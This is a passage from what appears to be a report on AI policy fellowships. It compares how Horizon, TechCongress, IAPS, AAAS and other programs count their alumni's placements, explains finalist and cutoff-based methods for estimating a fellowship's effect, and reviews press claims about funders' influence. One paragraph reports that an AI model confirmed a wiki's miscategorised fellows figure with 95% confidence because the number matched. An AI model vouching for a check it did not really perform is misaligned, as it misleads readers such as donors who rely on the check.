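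Horizon's totals are even easier to mix up. The January advertisement counts 80 or more fellows as placed, but it also says the fellowship has helped over 100 experts fill policy roles. The difference is probably the 2026 class, whose 35 fellows did not yet have hosts. Horizon's review of 2025, published the same month, says over 150 people moved into emerging technology policy through its programs, which seems to include people who used its other services. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)* attributes "many dozens" of job changes to events, advice and headhunting, which together had reached more than 1,000 people. The totals are therefore compatible, but only the 80 is limited to fellows who already had a host.

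Other websites have blurred these distinctions. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) quotes the review correctly but records the number as "Fellows Placed: 150". An AI model checked the entry against the review and confirmed it with 95% confidence, apparently because the number matched, even though the category did not. An AI-written summary of Horizon's 2025 call on an effective altruism website, also titled *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, changed "policy and government" roles to government roles. A donor relying on these two pages would think Horizon had placed nearly twice as many fellows as it had and that almost all its alumni worked for the government.

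### TechCongress

Travis Moore told Roll Call that two-thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service and nonprofit organizations. On a job board, TechCongress makes the stronger claim that over two-thirds stay in the public sector. After her fellowship, Victoria Houed worked at the Commerce Department, so she counted under both definitions. She spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to make the US government more effective, and would then have counted only under Moore's.

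TechCongress also publishes a narrower figure in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), which reports that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, have become full-time congressional staff. Outsiders can partly check this, because TechCongress names the new offices of the five who came from the 2025 class of 14. If Moore's two-thirds is right, roughly 50 other fellows went to agencies, nonprofits or other public bodies. The 130 is probably rounded up, since TechCongress gives a total of nearly 140 even after adding 15 fellows in January 2026. TechCongress describes the 35 as "serving as staffers", but it seems to have added the latest five to everyone who had ever taken such a job, and some of those people have presumably left.

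The staff figure reflects TechCongress's goal more closely than the two-thirds figure does. The program hopes that congressional offices will see the value of technical expertise and create permanent posts for it. In Shorr's 2018 evaluation, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, the clearest form of success is therefore a host that keeps its fellow as permanent staff. By then, two fellows had stayed on, one with Senator Ron Wyden and one with Senator Brian Schatz. In 2025, Ilona Bodnar also stayed on at the Senate Homeland Security Committee, where TechCongress had placed her.

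David Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven supervisors. He wrote that judging performance was not his focus, but he did ask what the fellows had worked on. Seven had used letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings and only two had worked on bills. A list like this is better evidence of a fellow's contribution than a later job title, but compiling one for 130 people would take a lot of work.

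### Other programs

Several research programs name employers their alumni have joined but don't report placement rates. GovAI had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025, and it reports that alumni of its programs went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute that year, among other places. RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* lists the National Security Council, Congress, the EU AI Office and three AI companies as destinations for alumni of the Technology and Security Policy Center, who may include former staff as well as fellows. Such lists show that at least one person went to each employer, but they would look the same whether 5% or 60% of alumni had gone into government.

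Nine of the 27 selected alumni ERA lists are at GovAI, RAND, LawAI or IAPS, all of which have run fellowships. Some of the demand for alumni therefore comes from organizations that train newcomers, and these placements are little evidence of demand in government.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* estimates that about 80% of fellows from nine programs, including GovAI, ERA, Talos and IAPS, were working in AI safety. The dataset of 647 people includes current participants, who are in the field by definition, which would tend to raise the rate. So would leaving out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, since people who have moved to an unrelated job have less reason to mention it. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement rather than a formal definition of AI safety work, and describes the result as directional. The 80% also does not measure entry into government, because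 a third of the profiles come from MATS, a mainly technical program, and most of the people still in the field work for nonprofits.

The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for early-career technologists, used a stricter category. U.S. Digital Corps (2024) reports that 95% of its first cohort chose to continue in government. Its *Navigating the civic tech terrain* (2024) gives the cohort's size as 38, so 36 stayed. However, the government had already hired these fellows, whereas a Horizon fellow whose host has no vacancy must find another job. The count was also taken only about two months after the fellows' two years ended.

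| Program | Rate | What counts | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Over 90% | A full-time policy or government job after the fellowship | No date or number of alumni |
| TechCongress | Two-thirds | Public service or nonprofit work | TechCongress also claims this share for the public sector alone |
| TechCongress | 27% | A full-time job on congressional staff | Some have probably left since |
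| Talos | 70% | A role that directly contributes to advanced AI policy and safety | No split between think tanks and public bodies |
| U.S. Digital Corps, first cohort | 95% | Continuing in government | Very early count |
| Nine programs (Clay) | About 80% | AI safety work, in Clay's judgement | Current fellows in the data, no formal definition |

### An invented example

Suppose a program surveys all 60 of its alumni, and 45 of the 50 who reply work in policy. The program can truthfully report that 90% of respondents work in policy, but it has confirmed this for only 75% of its alumni (45 of 60). The true rate could be anywhere from 75%, if none of the ten who didn't reply work in policy, to 92%, if all ten do. It is probably nearer 75% if people who have left the field are less likely to reply.

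Suppose that 30 of the 60 would have entered policy without the fellowship. If the 45 are the only alumni in policy, the program added 15 people, a counterfactual effect of 25 percentage points. At $150,000 per fellow, about the minimum cost of a standard fellow's year at Horizon, the program would have spent $9 million, or $200,000 for each alumnus in policy and $600,000 for each person it added. A donor comparing fellowships needs the cost per person added, but no published rate is enough to calculate it.

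Nobody can observe how many fellows would have worked in policy without the fellowship. Some members of Open Philanthropy's first class were already well established in the field. Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow and then a senior director of congressional and federal relations at the American Psychological Association. Krystal Jackson had already been a fellow on the CyberAI project at CSET, which then became her host. Max Katz, by contrast, came to Senator Martin Heinrich's office from the chipmaker Nvidia. If all three stayed in policy, they would count equally in a retention rate, but the fellowship probably changed Katz's career the most.

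Programs can also ask alumni what difference the fellowship made. In a testimonial published by ERA, one former fellow thought it highly likely that they would not have their current job without the fellowship. But people find this hard to judge, and grateful alumni may give a program too much credit. Comparing fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place would give better evidence. Even if that comparison showed that a fellowship had brought extra people into government, their number would overstate the government's gain if equally good candidates would otherwise have filled the same jobs.

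### How to track a class from public rosters

If a program publishes its fellows' names, anyone can check its claims about alumni by following one class through public sources. Setting the rules for categorizing outcomes before looking anyone up helps avoid stretching a category to fit a borderline case.

A count of the class should include everyone who started, even people who dropped out. Saving a copy of the roster helps because programs revise their websites. Sources can disagree even about the size of a current class. TechCongress's 2026 class, for example, has 15 or 16 fellows, depending on the source.

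The researcher should then check everyone's job at the same intervals, such as one year and three years after the fellowship ended. Looking up all alumni today would mix people who finished last month with people who have had five years to change careers. A fast-growing program will have many recent alumni, and its rate may look better for that reason alone.

The job categories should at least separate government, think tanks and other nonprofits, AI companies, study, further fellowships and everything else. The researcher should also record whether the person already had the job before the fellowship. Some jobs will be hard to classify. Dhruv Kathuria, one of the five TechCongress fellows who joined the congressional staff in 2025, handles emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, but also labor, trade, consumer protection and telecommunications. His job is clearly government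 work, but a researcher who counts only AI policy would need a rule for jobs that mix it with other issues. Ideally, two people would classify each job independently and report how often they disagreed.

Alumni the researcher can't find should stay in the total. It is fairest to report both a low rate, which assumes they have all left policy, and a high rate, which assumes they have all stayed. An employer's staff page is better evidence than an old LinkedIn profile, but some intelligence jobs won't appear in either.

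### Applying the method to twelve IAPS fellows

IAPS published the next steps of all twelve of its 2024 fellows after the fellowship ended that October.

| Next step | Number | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| New job at a think tank or policy nonprofit | 4 | Hiremath, Oueslati, Schmidt, Zoumpalova |
| Government or UN post that IAPS does not describe as new | 3 | Adan, Covino, Richard |
| Further fellowship, study or university work | 2 | Burga, Chung |
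| Job at an AI nonprofit after finishing a degree | 1 | Dean |
| Job at a technology company | 1 | Fayyaz |
| Planning to look for a policy role | 1 | Bernardi |

Counting only new policy jobs gives a rate of 4 in 12, or 33%. Including people who were working in government or at the UN raises it to 58%. Adding Burga, Chung and Dean brings it to 83%, and adding Rida Fayyaz, who joined Microsoft to work on responsible AI, brings it to 92%. IAPS claims none of these rates, but a program could defend any of them, depending on how it defined success.

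The clearest sign that the fellowship made a difference is that The Future Society hired Oueslati, Schmidt and Zoumpalova after all three did their projects there. It seems unlikely that the same small nonprofit would have hired all of them without first seeing their work, though they might have found policy jobs elsewhere. Christopher Covino continued as an adviser at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The fellowship may have made him better at that job, but a retention rate can't measure that improvement.

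With twelve people, one different outcome changes the rate by eight percentage points. IAPS wrote the descriptions itself, and several are plans rather than jobs. The class finished two years ago, so someone could now look up all twelve and see which plans worked out. Clay also counted 12 IAPS fellows and found that none had done another fellowship afterwards, although Christian Chung had planned to join one at RAND. Chung may not have gone, or Clay may have used a different list of fellowships or a slightly different group of fellows.

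### Founders Pledge's evaluation of Horizon

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, evaluated Horizon when the program had placed just over 50 fellows. Its report, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, draws on interviews with several current and former fellows and several other people in US policy. The interviewees vouched for Horizon's ability to get fellows good placements. All the fellows interviewed felt Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge also reported that every fellow who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service.

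Founders Pledge nevertheless thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. This caution was justified because recent fellows had had little time to leave, and those who planned to stay could change their minds. Horizon's later rate of over 90% is still very high, but some alumni have probably left policy since the evaluation.

Founders Pledge also does not say how many people it interviewed for its evaluation or how it chose them, and it doesn't mention talking to rejected applicants. It calls Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field, but it bases that recommendation more on Horizon's placements, team and network than on evidence about careers.

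Enough time has passed to study how the first class, which started in 2022, has fared. Open Philanthropy's roster lists the names, hosts and earlier jobs of all 15 members, so a new evaluation could follow them for four years and report separately on those who had already worked in policy.

### Do jobs at AI companies count as success?

GovAI tells applicants that its alumni have gone to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as to governments, think tanks and universities. RAND's list of where its alumni have gone also includes all three companies. TechCongress counts a fellow who joins an AI company as a loss in its retention rate, although its *Our impact* praises its alumni's success in both the public and private sectors.

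Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or about 30 people, worked at the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The estimate excludes people who were explicitly on safety teams, so the full share may be considerably higher. It also combines policy and technical programs, so the share for policy fellows alone may differ.

Some of these jobs can reasonably be counted as successes. AI companies write many of their own safety rules, and their staff may learn about a danger long before a regulator does. GovAI says it wants to help decision-makers in industry as well as government, so an alumnus who improves a company's safety tests serves its mission. Some alumni may later return to government with knowledge very hard to get from outside a company.

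Other jobs could work against a program's aims. A former congressional fellow who joins a company's policy team may help it lobby against new rules, and would know which staff to call. An alumnus who makes models more capable may add to the risks that the program's donors wanted to reduce. One reader of Clay's analysis called the number of alumni in such work a critical unanswered question.

A job or organization can also serve both purposes. GovAI says its alumni launched Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations that can help leading AI companies find dangers. Trajectory Labs also builds environments for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. These environments may make the companies' models safer, more capable or both.

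Alumni counted as working at AI companies did not always get there through the fellowship. For example, IAPS's profile of Zaina Siyed, a 2025 fellow, already lists OpenAI as Siyed's employer. If Siyed stays there, the count will include Siyed without any change of job.

A program that raises money to bring expertise into government should not count a job at an AI company as a success. A program that aims to reduce AI risks wherever it can might reasonably count a safety job there, but not one in sales. If programs reported safety, policy and other company jobs separately, readers who disagree about which jobs count as successes could still use the same figures.

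## What older science and technology fellowships show about careers

AI policy fellowships are too new to show where their alumni will be in twenty years, but older programs in science, health and public administration have alumni who have since had whole careers. The best known is the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, which AAAS has run since 1973, but AAAS publishes little about its alumni's careers. The strongest evidence that fellowships lead people into government comes from four other programs.

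### The AAAS fellowships

AAAS's *Program History* reports 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and 4,645 alumni, about forty times as many people as Horizon has placed. Fellows spend a year in the federal government, and many renew for a second. Applicants normally need a doctorate, but engineers with a master's degree and three years of experience can apply. Fellows have ranged from people in their late twenties to retired scientists in their early seventies.

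About half of fellows stay in policy when their class finishes, a quarter return to their previous field and a quarter move into something new, according to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*. AAAS doesn't say which classes it counted or how many alumni replied. It also doesn't separate government jobs from nonprofit ones, so the share who stay in government could be well below half. The split describes what people do when the fellowship ends, which may differ from what they do five years later.

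AAAS's *About Alumni* also reports, again without a sample or response rate, that 76% of alumni continued to advocate for a specific policy, 88% gained lasting professional connections and 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems. None of these is a career outcome, since a chemist who went back to the laboratory could count towards all three.

Her return would not necessarily be a failure. The Robert Wood Johnson health policy fellowships, the other program that shaped TechCongress, expect many fellows to go home and use what they learned. In the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Decades of Impact*, Philip Marion, a fellow in 1994–95, doubts the fellowship helped his career but is certain it changed it. The foundation offers stories like his rather than figures, so readers can see what a good outcome looks like but not how common it is.

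### What host offices reported at USAID

The most detailed records of AAAS fellows at work come from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which hosted 133 of them between 2018 and 2022. USAID's *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* includes an optional survey of host offices. One office replied in the first year. After the program managers encouraged offices to take part, 14 replied in 2019–20 and 28 in 2020–21. The managers scheduled 38 site visits in 2020–21, so about three-quarters of the hosts responded that year if each reply covered one fellow.

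Hosts rated the fellows highly, with average ratings from 4.3 to 4.9 on a five-point scale over the last two years. They agreed especially strongly that fellows had done valuable work the office would not otherwise have completed. They gave the lowest ratings, 4.29 and then 4.46, to the value of the fellow's specific disciplinary knowledge. General scientific and technical skills, such as research methods, scored 4.79 in both years. Few hosts replied, so the difference may be partly chance, but it suggests that an office can find a scientist useful without needing that person's specialty.

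Disappointed supervisors may have been less likely to answer an optional survey, and hosts had helped choose their own fellows. However, USAID paid for these fellows through a contractor, and an agency's willingness to keep paying is perhaps better evidence of value than a high rating. Horizon's fellows, by contrast, cost their hosts nothing.

The fellows' comments were more mixed. Many praised their mentors, but others complained about health insurance, the contractor's replacement and a year of remote work during the pandemic. One fellow switched placements to use their academic expertise. Another asked the program to make clear which posts were technical and which were administrative.

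USAID hired "a number of fellows" directly, and one wrote happily that the fellowship had turned into a more permanent position. The report's summary does not give the number of hires, which would have been the most useful career figure in the report.

### California's science fellows

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonpartisan nonprofit, copied the AAAS model in 2009 and began placing scientists in the state legislature. Alberts et al. (2025) describe the program's first 15 years. When the program began, Alberts sat on the boards of both CCST and the main early funder, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, so this is an insider's account, though they are frank about some early mistakes.

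The program had trained 172 fellows by the time of the article. As of 2024, roughly 84% of alumni worked in policy-related careers, with 36% in California state government and 48% in related roles in Sacramento, the state capital.

A figure from a year earlier is higher. The legislature or state agencies had hired more than 50% of fellows since they finished, according to UCSB GradPost's *2024 CCST Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* (2023). Both figures can be right, because the earlier one covers everyone the state had ever hired and the later one covers only people who still worked there. If both are right, more than a quarter of the fellows the state hired had left by 2024.

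The Moore Foundation's grant agreement led CCST to hire outside consultants, who evaluated the program regularly during its first decade. They interviewed fellows, legislative staff and selectors, read the program's files and watched selection interviews. They mainly wanted to know whether fellows' technical advice had affected whether bills were approved, improved or rejected. That effect is closer to the program's purpose than the jobs fellows took later.

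A survey after the first decade reached 67 former fellows, roughly two-thirds of the alumni at the time, assuming about ten fellows a year. 89% said their office had changed course after they gave advice on an incorrect technical interpretation, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. However, the fellows were judging their own influence. Sam Blakeslee, a California state senator, gave a more independent account, saying that fellows could identify when lobbyists were misusing poor science, which saved legislators from embarrassment.

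Other programs report different results partly because they have different aims. California Sea Grant runs a one-year fellowship for recent graduates interested in coasts and oceans. According to *How California Sea Grant's State Fellowship Program Fuels Careers in Coastal Conservation*, 80% of participants in a given year go on to jobs in policy or resource management. The Canadian program described in *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows* places researchers in health organizations, and its largest group of alumni went to universities.

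| Program | Reported outcome | When | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | About 50% stay in policy | End of the fellowship | "Each year's" class, no sample given |
| California science fellows | Over 50% hired by the state | At any time after the fellowship | Fellows up to about 2023 |
| California science fellows | 36% in state government, 84% in policy-related careers | 2024 | Alumni |
| California Sea Grant | 80% in policy or resource management | After the fellowship | Participants in a given year |
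| Canadian health fellows | 29% in the public sector, 37% in universities | After the fellowship | 87 alumni whose jobs the researchers could trace |

Ranking these programs by their percentages would make little sense because the programs have different aims. A coastal scientist at a state agency is a success for Sea Grant, while a professor who works closely with hospitals may be one for the Canadian program. Sisti, Smith and colleagues, who mapped American programs that train researchers for policy work, found little existing data on what such programs achieve.

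### Why alumni surveys cannot isolate a program's effect

People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and selectors then choose the most promising of them. California's program rates candidates on their commitment to its mission and ranks that criterion above scientific ability. If its alumni later work in public service, that is partly because the program selected for that commitment.

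As the invented example of 60 alumni showed, measuring a fellowship's counterfactual effect requires an estimate of how many fellows would have worked in policy anyway. That estimate requires data on similar people who did not become fellows. A larger sample or a perfect response rate would make California's 84% more accurate but would not supply that comparison.

Even a long record does not separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. CCST changed its selection criteria during the first five years, so if later classes stayed in policy more often, that could be because the training improved or because the selectors got better at finding people who would stay.

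### Comparing fellows with finalists

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows with finalists who did not receive an offer or a placement. It covers 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of four American programs. The best known is the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a route into federal agencies for people with recent graduate degrees. The others are Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project, which also place people in public bodies.

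The researchers took job histories from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. They followed applicants from ten years before they applied to up to nine years after. This avoids surveying alumni, but it misses people without a profile and depends on everyone else keeping theirs up to date.

Fellows and finalists might have differed from the start, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose that 20% of fellows and 15% of finalists worked in government before applying, and that 70% and 35% did so afterwards. The fellows' share rose by 50 percentage points and the finalists' by 20, so the estimated effect is 30 points. Comparing the groups only afterwards would have given 35 points, which includes the five-point gap that existed before they applied.

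The study's actual estimate is also that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than comparable finalists to have a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed with time but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Linos and colleagues found no evidence that fellows were simply more likely to be employed, or that finalists were more likely to be studying.

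Of the finalists, 57% worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. A program that counted everyone who ever took a government job would therefore need to compare its rate with something like 57%, not zero. Finalists were more likely than fellows to work elsewhere, by 12 percentage points in education or academia, seven in professional services such as consulting or law, and six at software companies, banks and other private employers.

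The method assumes that, without the fellowship, the two groups' careers would have changed in the same way. This may slightly overstate the programs' effect. Interviewers may have rejected some finalists because they sensed that those people would soon lose interest in government, and agencies may have declined to place others because they would not have hired them for ordinary jobs either. Neither problem would show up in job histories from before the application. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain all 30 points among people who had reached the final stage.

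Why fellowships work is less clear, because the study cannot separate the possible reasons. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, and some fellows avoid much of that wait because their agency can hire them directly when the fellowship ends. Others may stay because they have learned how government works or made friends there. If direct hiring explains most of the effect, a fellowship whose hosts have no vacancies would achieve much less.

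### People on either side of the cutoff

A program that scores its applicants could get a more convincing estimate of its effect by looking only at people near the cutoff. If it interviews 20 people for ten places and ranks them, the person in first place probably differs a lot from the person in 20th, but the tenth may have beaten the eleventh by half a point because an interviewer was in a good mood. Only the tenth becomes a fellow, so the choice between those two is close to random. If, over many classes, people just above the cutoff enter government much more often than people just below it, the fellowship is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

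The researcher plots everyone's later career against their score and fits a separate line on each side of the cutoff. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. High scorers may be more likely to enter government anyway, but that would make the lines slope without creating a gap between them.

Some people turn down their offers, and others get in from a waiting list. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the cutoff become fellows, compared with 10% of those just below it. Three years later, 60% of those just above and 40% of those just below work in government. The 20-point jump came from an 80-point difference in participation, so the researcher divides 20 by 80. The effect is 25 percentage points for the applicants whose place depended on which side of the cutoff they landed on.

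The design fails if selectors know where the cutoff will fall and raise a favorite's score to get them over it. It also provides little evidence about the strongest candidates, who might have done well anywhere or might have gained the most. But a program deciding whether to fund ten more places needs evidence about candidates near the cutoff, because they would fill those places.

AAAS already collects most of the information such a study needs. According to USAID, three alumni score each application, and about three candidates per place go forward to a selection committee. At least four committee members score those candidates again, and the committee then interviews about two per place and ranks them. The ranking after the interviews would be the best place to look for a jump, because the earlier committee scores only inform a discussion. Finalists still have to find a host office, so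 the researcher would need to adjust for those who don't find one in the same way as for people who decline an offer.

No policy fellowship seems to have published an estimate comparing applicants just above and just below its cutoff, so the finalist study's 30 points is the closest substitute. AI programs would struggle to produce such an estimate alone because they are small. If about half the people on each side entered government, comparing 30 people with 30 would give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, too wide to distinguish a 20-point effect from luck. Reducing the margin to ten points would take nearly 200 people on each side, more than Horizon or TechCongress has ever placed. Several programs could reach that number together if they saved their interview scores and agreed on how to classify jobs.

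### What carries over to AI policy

California's experience with selecting fellows probably applies to AI fellowships too. CCST first chose fellows mainly for their publications and for how well they defended their research in interviews that resembled oral exams. It got excellent scientists, but a few had trouble settling in because legislative work required them to act quickly on little information, cover subjects outside their expertise and respect political views they disagreed with. Fellows face these demands whatever their field, including engineers who know a great deal about language models. An AI program that selects mainly for technical brilliance could easily repeat CCST's mistake.

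The AAAS career split is a less reliable guide to what AI fellows will do. A biologist on leave from a university has a job to return to, which helps explain why a quarter of each class goes back to its old field. Many AI fellows are just starting their careers and have no job to return to. AAAS fellows also come from many fields, and the USAID survey suggests that their hosts valued broad analytical skills most. AI programs promise hosts expertise in one subject, which makes it easier to explain why an office needs a fellow, but an alumnus who knows only AI may have fewer government jobs to choose from.

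Older programs for technologists already had trouble keeping alumni in government, and high pay in the AI industry should make this harder for AI fellowships. Sarah Schacht studied Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and FUSE Corps, which bring technologists and other professionals into government, over periods ending in 2019. She concluded that such programs needed to do more to keep people in government jobs afterwards, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

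An AI fellowship may have at least as large an effect as the ones in the finalist study, because high pay at AI companies also attracts the finalists who aren't selected. If nearly all of those finalists went to AI companies, a fellowship that kept only 40% of its alumni in government could still have changed many careers.

Who funds a fellowship may also affect fellows' careers. USAID paid for its own fellows, and California contributed $31.5 million between 2019 and 2023, which helped CCST build an endowment that supports up to ten fellows a year. A public body that has helped fund a fellowship may find it easier to create a permanent job than an office whose fellows were paid for entirely by a donor. AI fellowships rely much more on a few private donors, so their hosts have had less reason to plan for what happens when the money stops.

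The older programs also benefited from fairly stable public employers. Alumni who entered federal service in the 1990s could expect their agencies to survive. WABE's *Young people who aspired to government service dismayed by Trump* reports that the Trump administration has since ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program and dismantled USAID, where one of the program's fellows worked. An effect that lasted eight years for earlier cohorts may not last as long for people who start now.

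AI fellowships may benefit as their alumni advance and can host fellows themselves. Laura Shybut was mentored by an alum when she was a California fellow, and later mentored fellows herself. She is now chief consultant to a legislative committee on utilities and energy, and has hosted fellows in her office for five years. Most AI fellows don't yet hold posts that would let them do this. When they do, they may create places in offices that would not have considered a fellow before, but a survey taken a year after the fellowship would be too early to detect this.

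Future studies of AI fellowships will have to account for competition between programs, which was mostly not a problem for studies of the older ones. Someone who narrowly misses a place at Horizon may well join TechCongress or IAPS a few months later. Comparing that person with a Horizon fellow would measure the difference between two fellowships rather than between a fellowship and none. If the two had similar careers, Horizon might appear to have no effect even though both programs had helped. Researchers would need to record which other fellowships the finalists took and look separately at those who took none. However, people who give up after one rejection may already have been less committed to policy.

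## The dispute over funders' influence

AI policy fellowships depend heavily on a few private donors, and critics argue that those donors gain influence over public decisions through the fellows they fund. These critics fear capture, in which public decisions come to serve a funder or an industry rather than the public. The argument reached a wide audience in October 2023, when the news outlet Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused on Horizon and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had launched it.

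### What Politico reported in 2023

Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer mainly relied on for AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licenses for companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives.

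Politico also reported on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and one of its senior program officers, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board.

Politico and the critics it interviewed concluded from these facts that the network was pushing Washington to focus on catastrophic risks rather than current problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. They also concluded that it favored licensing, which would help the leading companies.

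The evidence that fellows had done any of this was much weaker. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and was mainly helping with a commission on biotechnology. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Politico showed that fellows worked close to the people writing AI bills, but not that they had changed a bill or that Open Philanthropy had asked them to.

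The claim about diverting attention depends on how much attention Congress has. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that people felt they would get "one shot" before Congress lost interest. A spokesperson for RAND, which had also received Open Philanthropy money, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Lawmakers have not lost interest since. State legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first half of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, and one bill in Congress would make chatbots verify their users' ages. But introducing a bill is easy, so these bills don't show that current harms have received enough attention.

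Some later accounts were less careful than Politico's. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune's AI newsletter, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. But Horizon's website listed fellows and where they worked, and Politico had taken some of its information from there. Both the Politico and Fortune articles cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as the legal basis for fellows in Congress, although the Act does not cover the offices of members or committees.

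### Would licensing favor the leading companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only some companies could meet the requirements of a licensing system, and that those companies would then face fewer competitors. She expected them to include OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued the reverse, saying that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies that already have vast resources, but not on start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

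Raji and Levine seem to have had different competitors in mind. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year in tests, security and legal work, and only developers of very powerful models need one. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on the license. A challenger with $100 million in revenue that wanted to build an equally powerful model would spend 20%, while a start-up with a small model would pay nothing. Levine is right about the start-up and Raji about the challenger. How much licensing protects the leaders depends on its cost and how many challengers it covers.

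The companies did not agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed the idea in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". This weakens the suggestion that Open Philanthropy's network was promoting a policy that both companies wanted. Federal review of new models is still voluntary three years later, so any push by the network for licensing has had little success.

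### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement itself. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. His objection does not depend on proof that a fellow changed a bill, just as a judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case even if nobody has shown bias.

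Stretton went further, saying that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress. But Open Philanthropy is a foundation, and Levine said its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic supports Stretton's objection better. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. That promise removes most of his personal profit motive, but his foundations would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

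Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, that its fellows disagreed about AI's existential dangers, and that Horizon did not direct them to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team worked as its consultants. Both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also fund congressional fellows. That comparison is a good answer to objections to all outside funding, but AAAS fellows come from many sciences, so one donor's views on one technology matter less there.

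David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices and was nominally independent of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

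### Jim Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Two years later, the conservative Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act that August. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill.

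Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and the bill could also help American AI companies that buy these chips. But the Examiner gave no evidence that the fellow had shaped the bill, and Banks's office did not respond when asked. The Examiner reported that the fellow was in the office when Banks and Senator Elizabeth Warren were writing letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's business in China, but did not specify whether the fellow was still there when Banks's staff drafted the bill.

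As the Examiner noted, national security hawks support export controls too. Banks may have held that view already and chosen a fellow who could help him act on it, in which case his views would explain both his choice of fellow and the bill. Stronger evidence of the fellow's influence would be a draft by the fellow, a colleague's account of who proposed the idea, or a change in Banks's position soon after the fellow arrived.

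The Examiner also cited two fellows whose Horizon profiles mentioned export controls. One had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, but almost any technology fellow there would probably work on export controls because the bureau administers them.

Horizon told the Examiner that it took no policy positions, that its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and that hosts entirely determined what fellows worked on. An anonymous source close to Horizon, relying on social contact with fellows, said that some were skeptical of export controls or effective altruism. Some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

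### Anthropic's allies and its stock market listing

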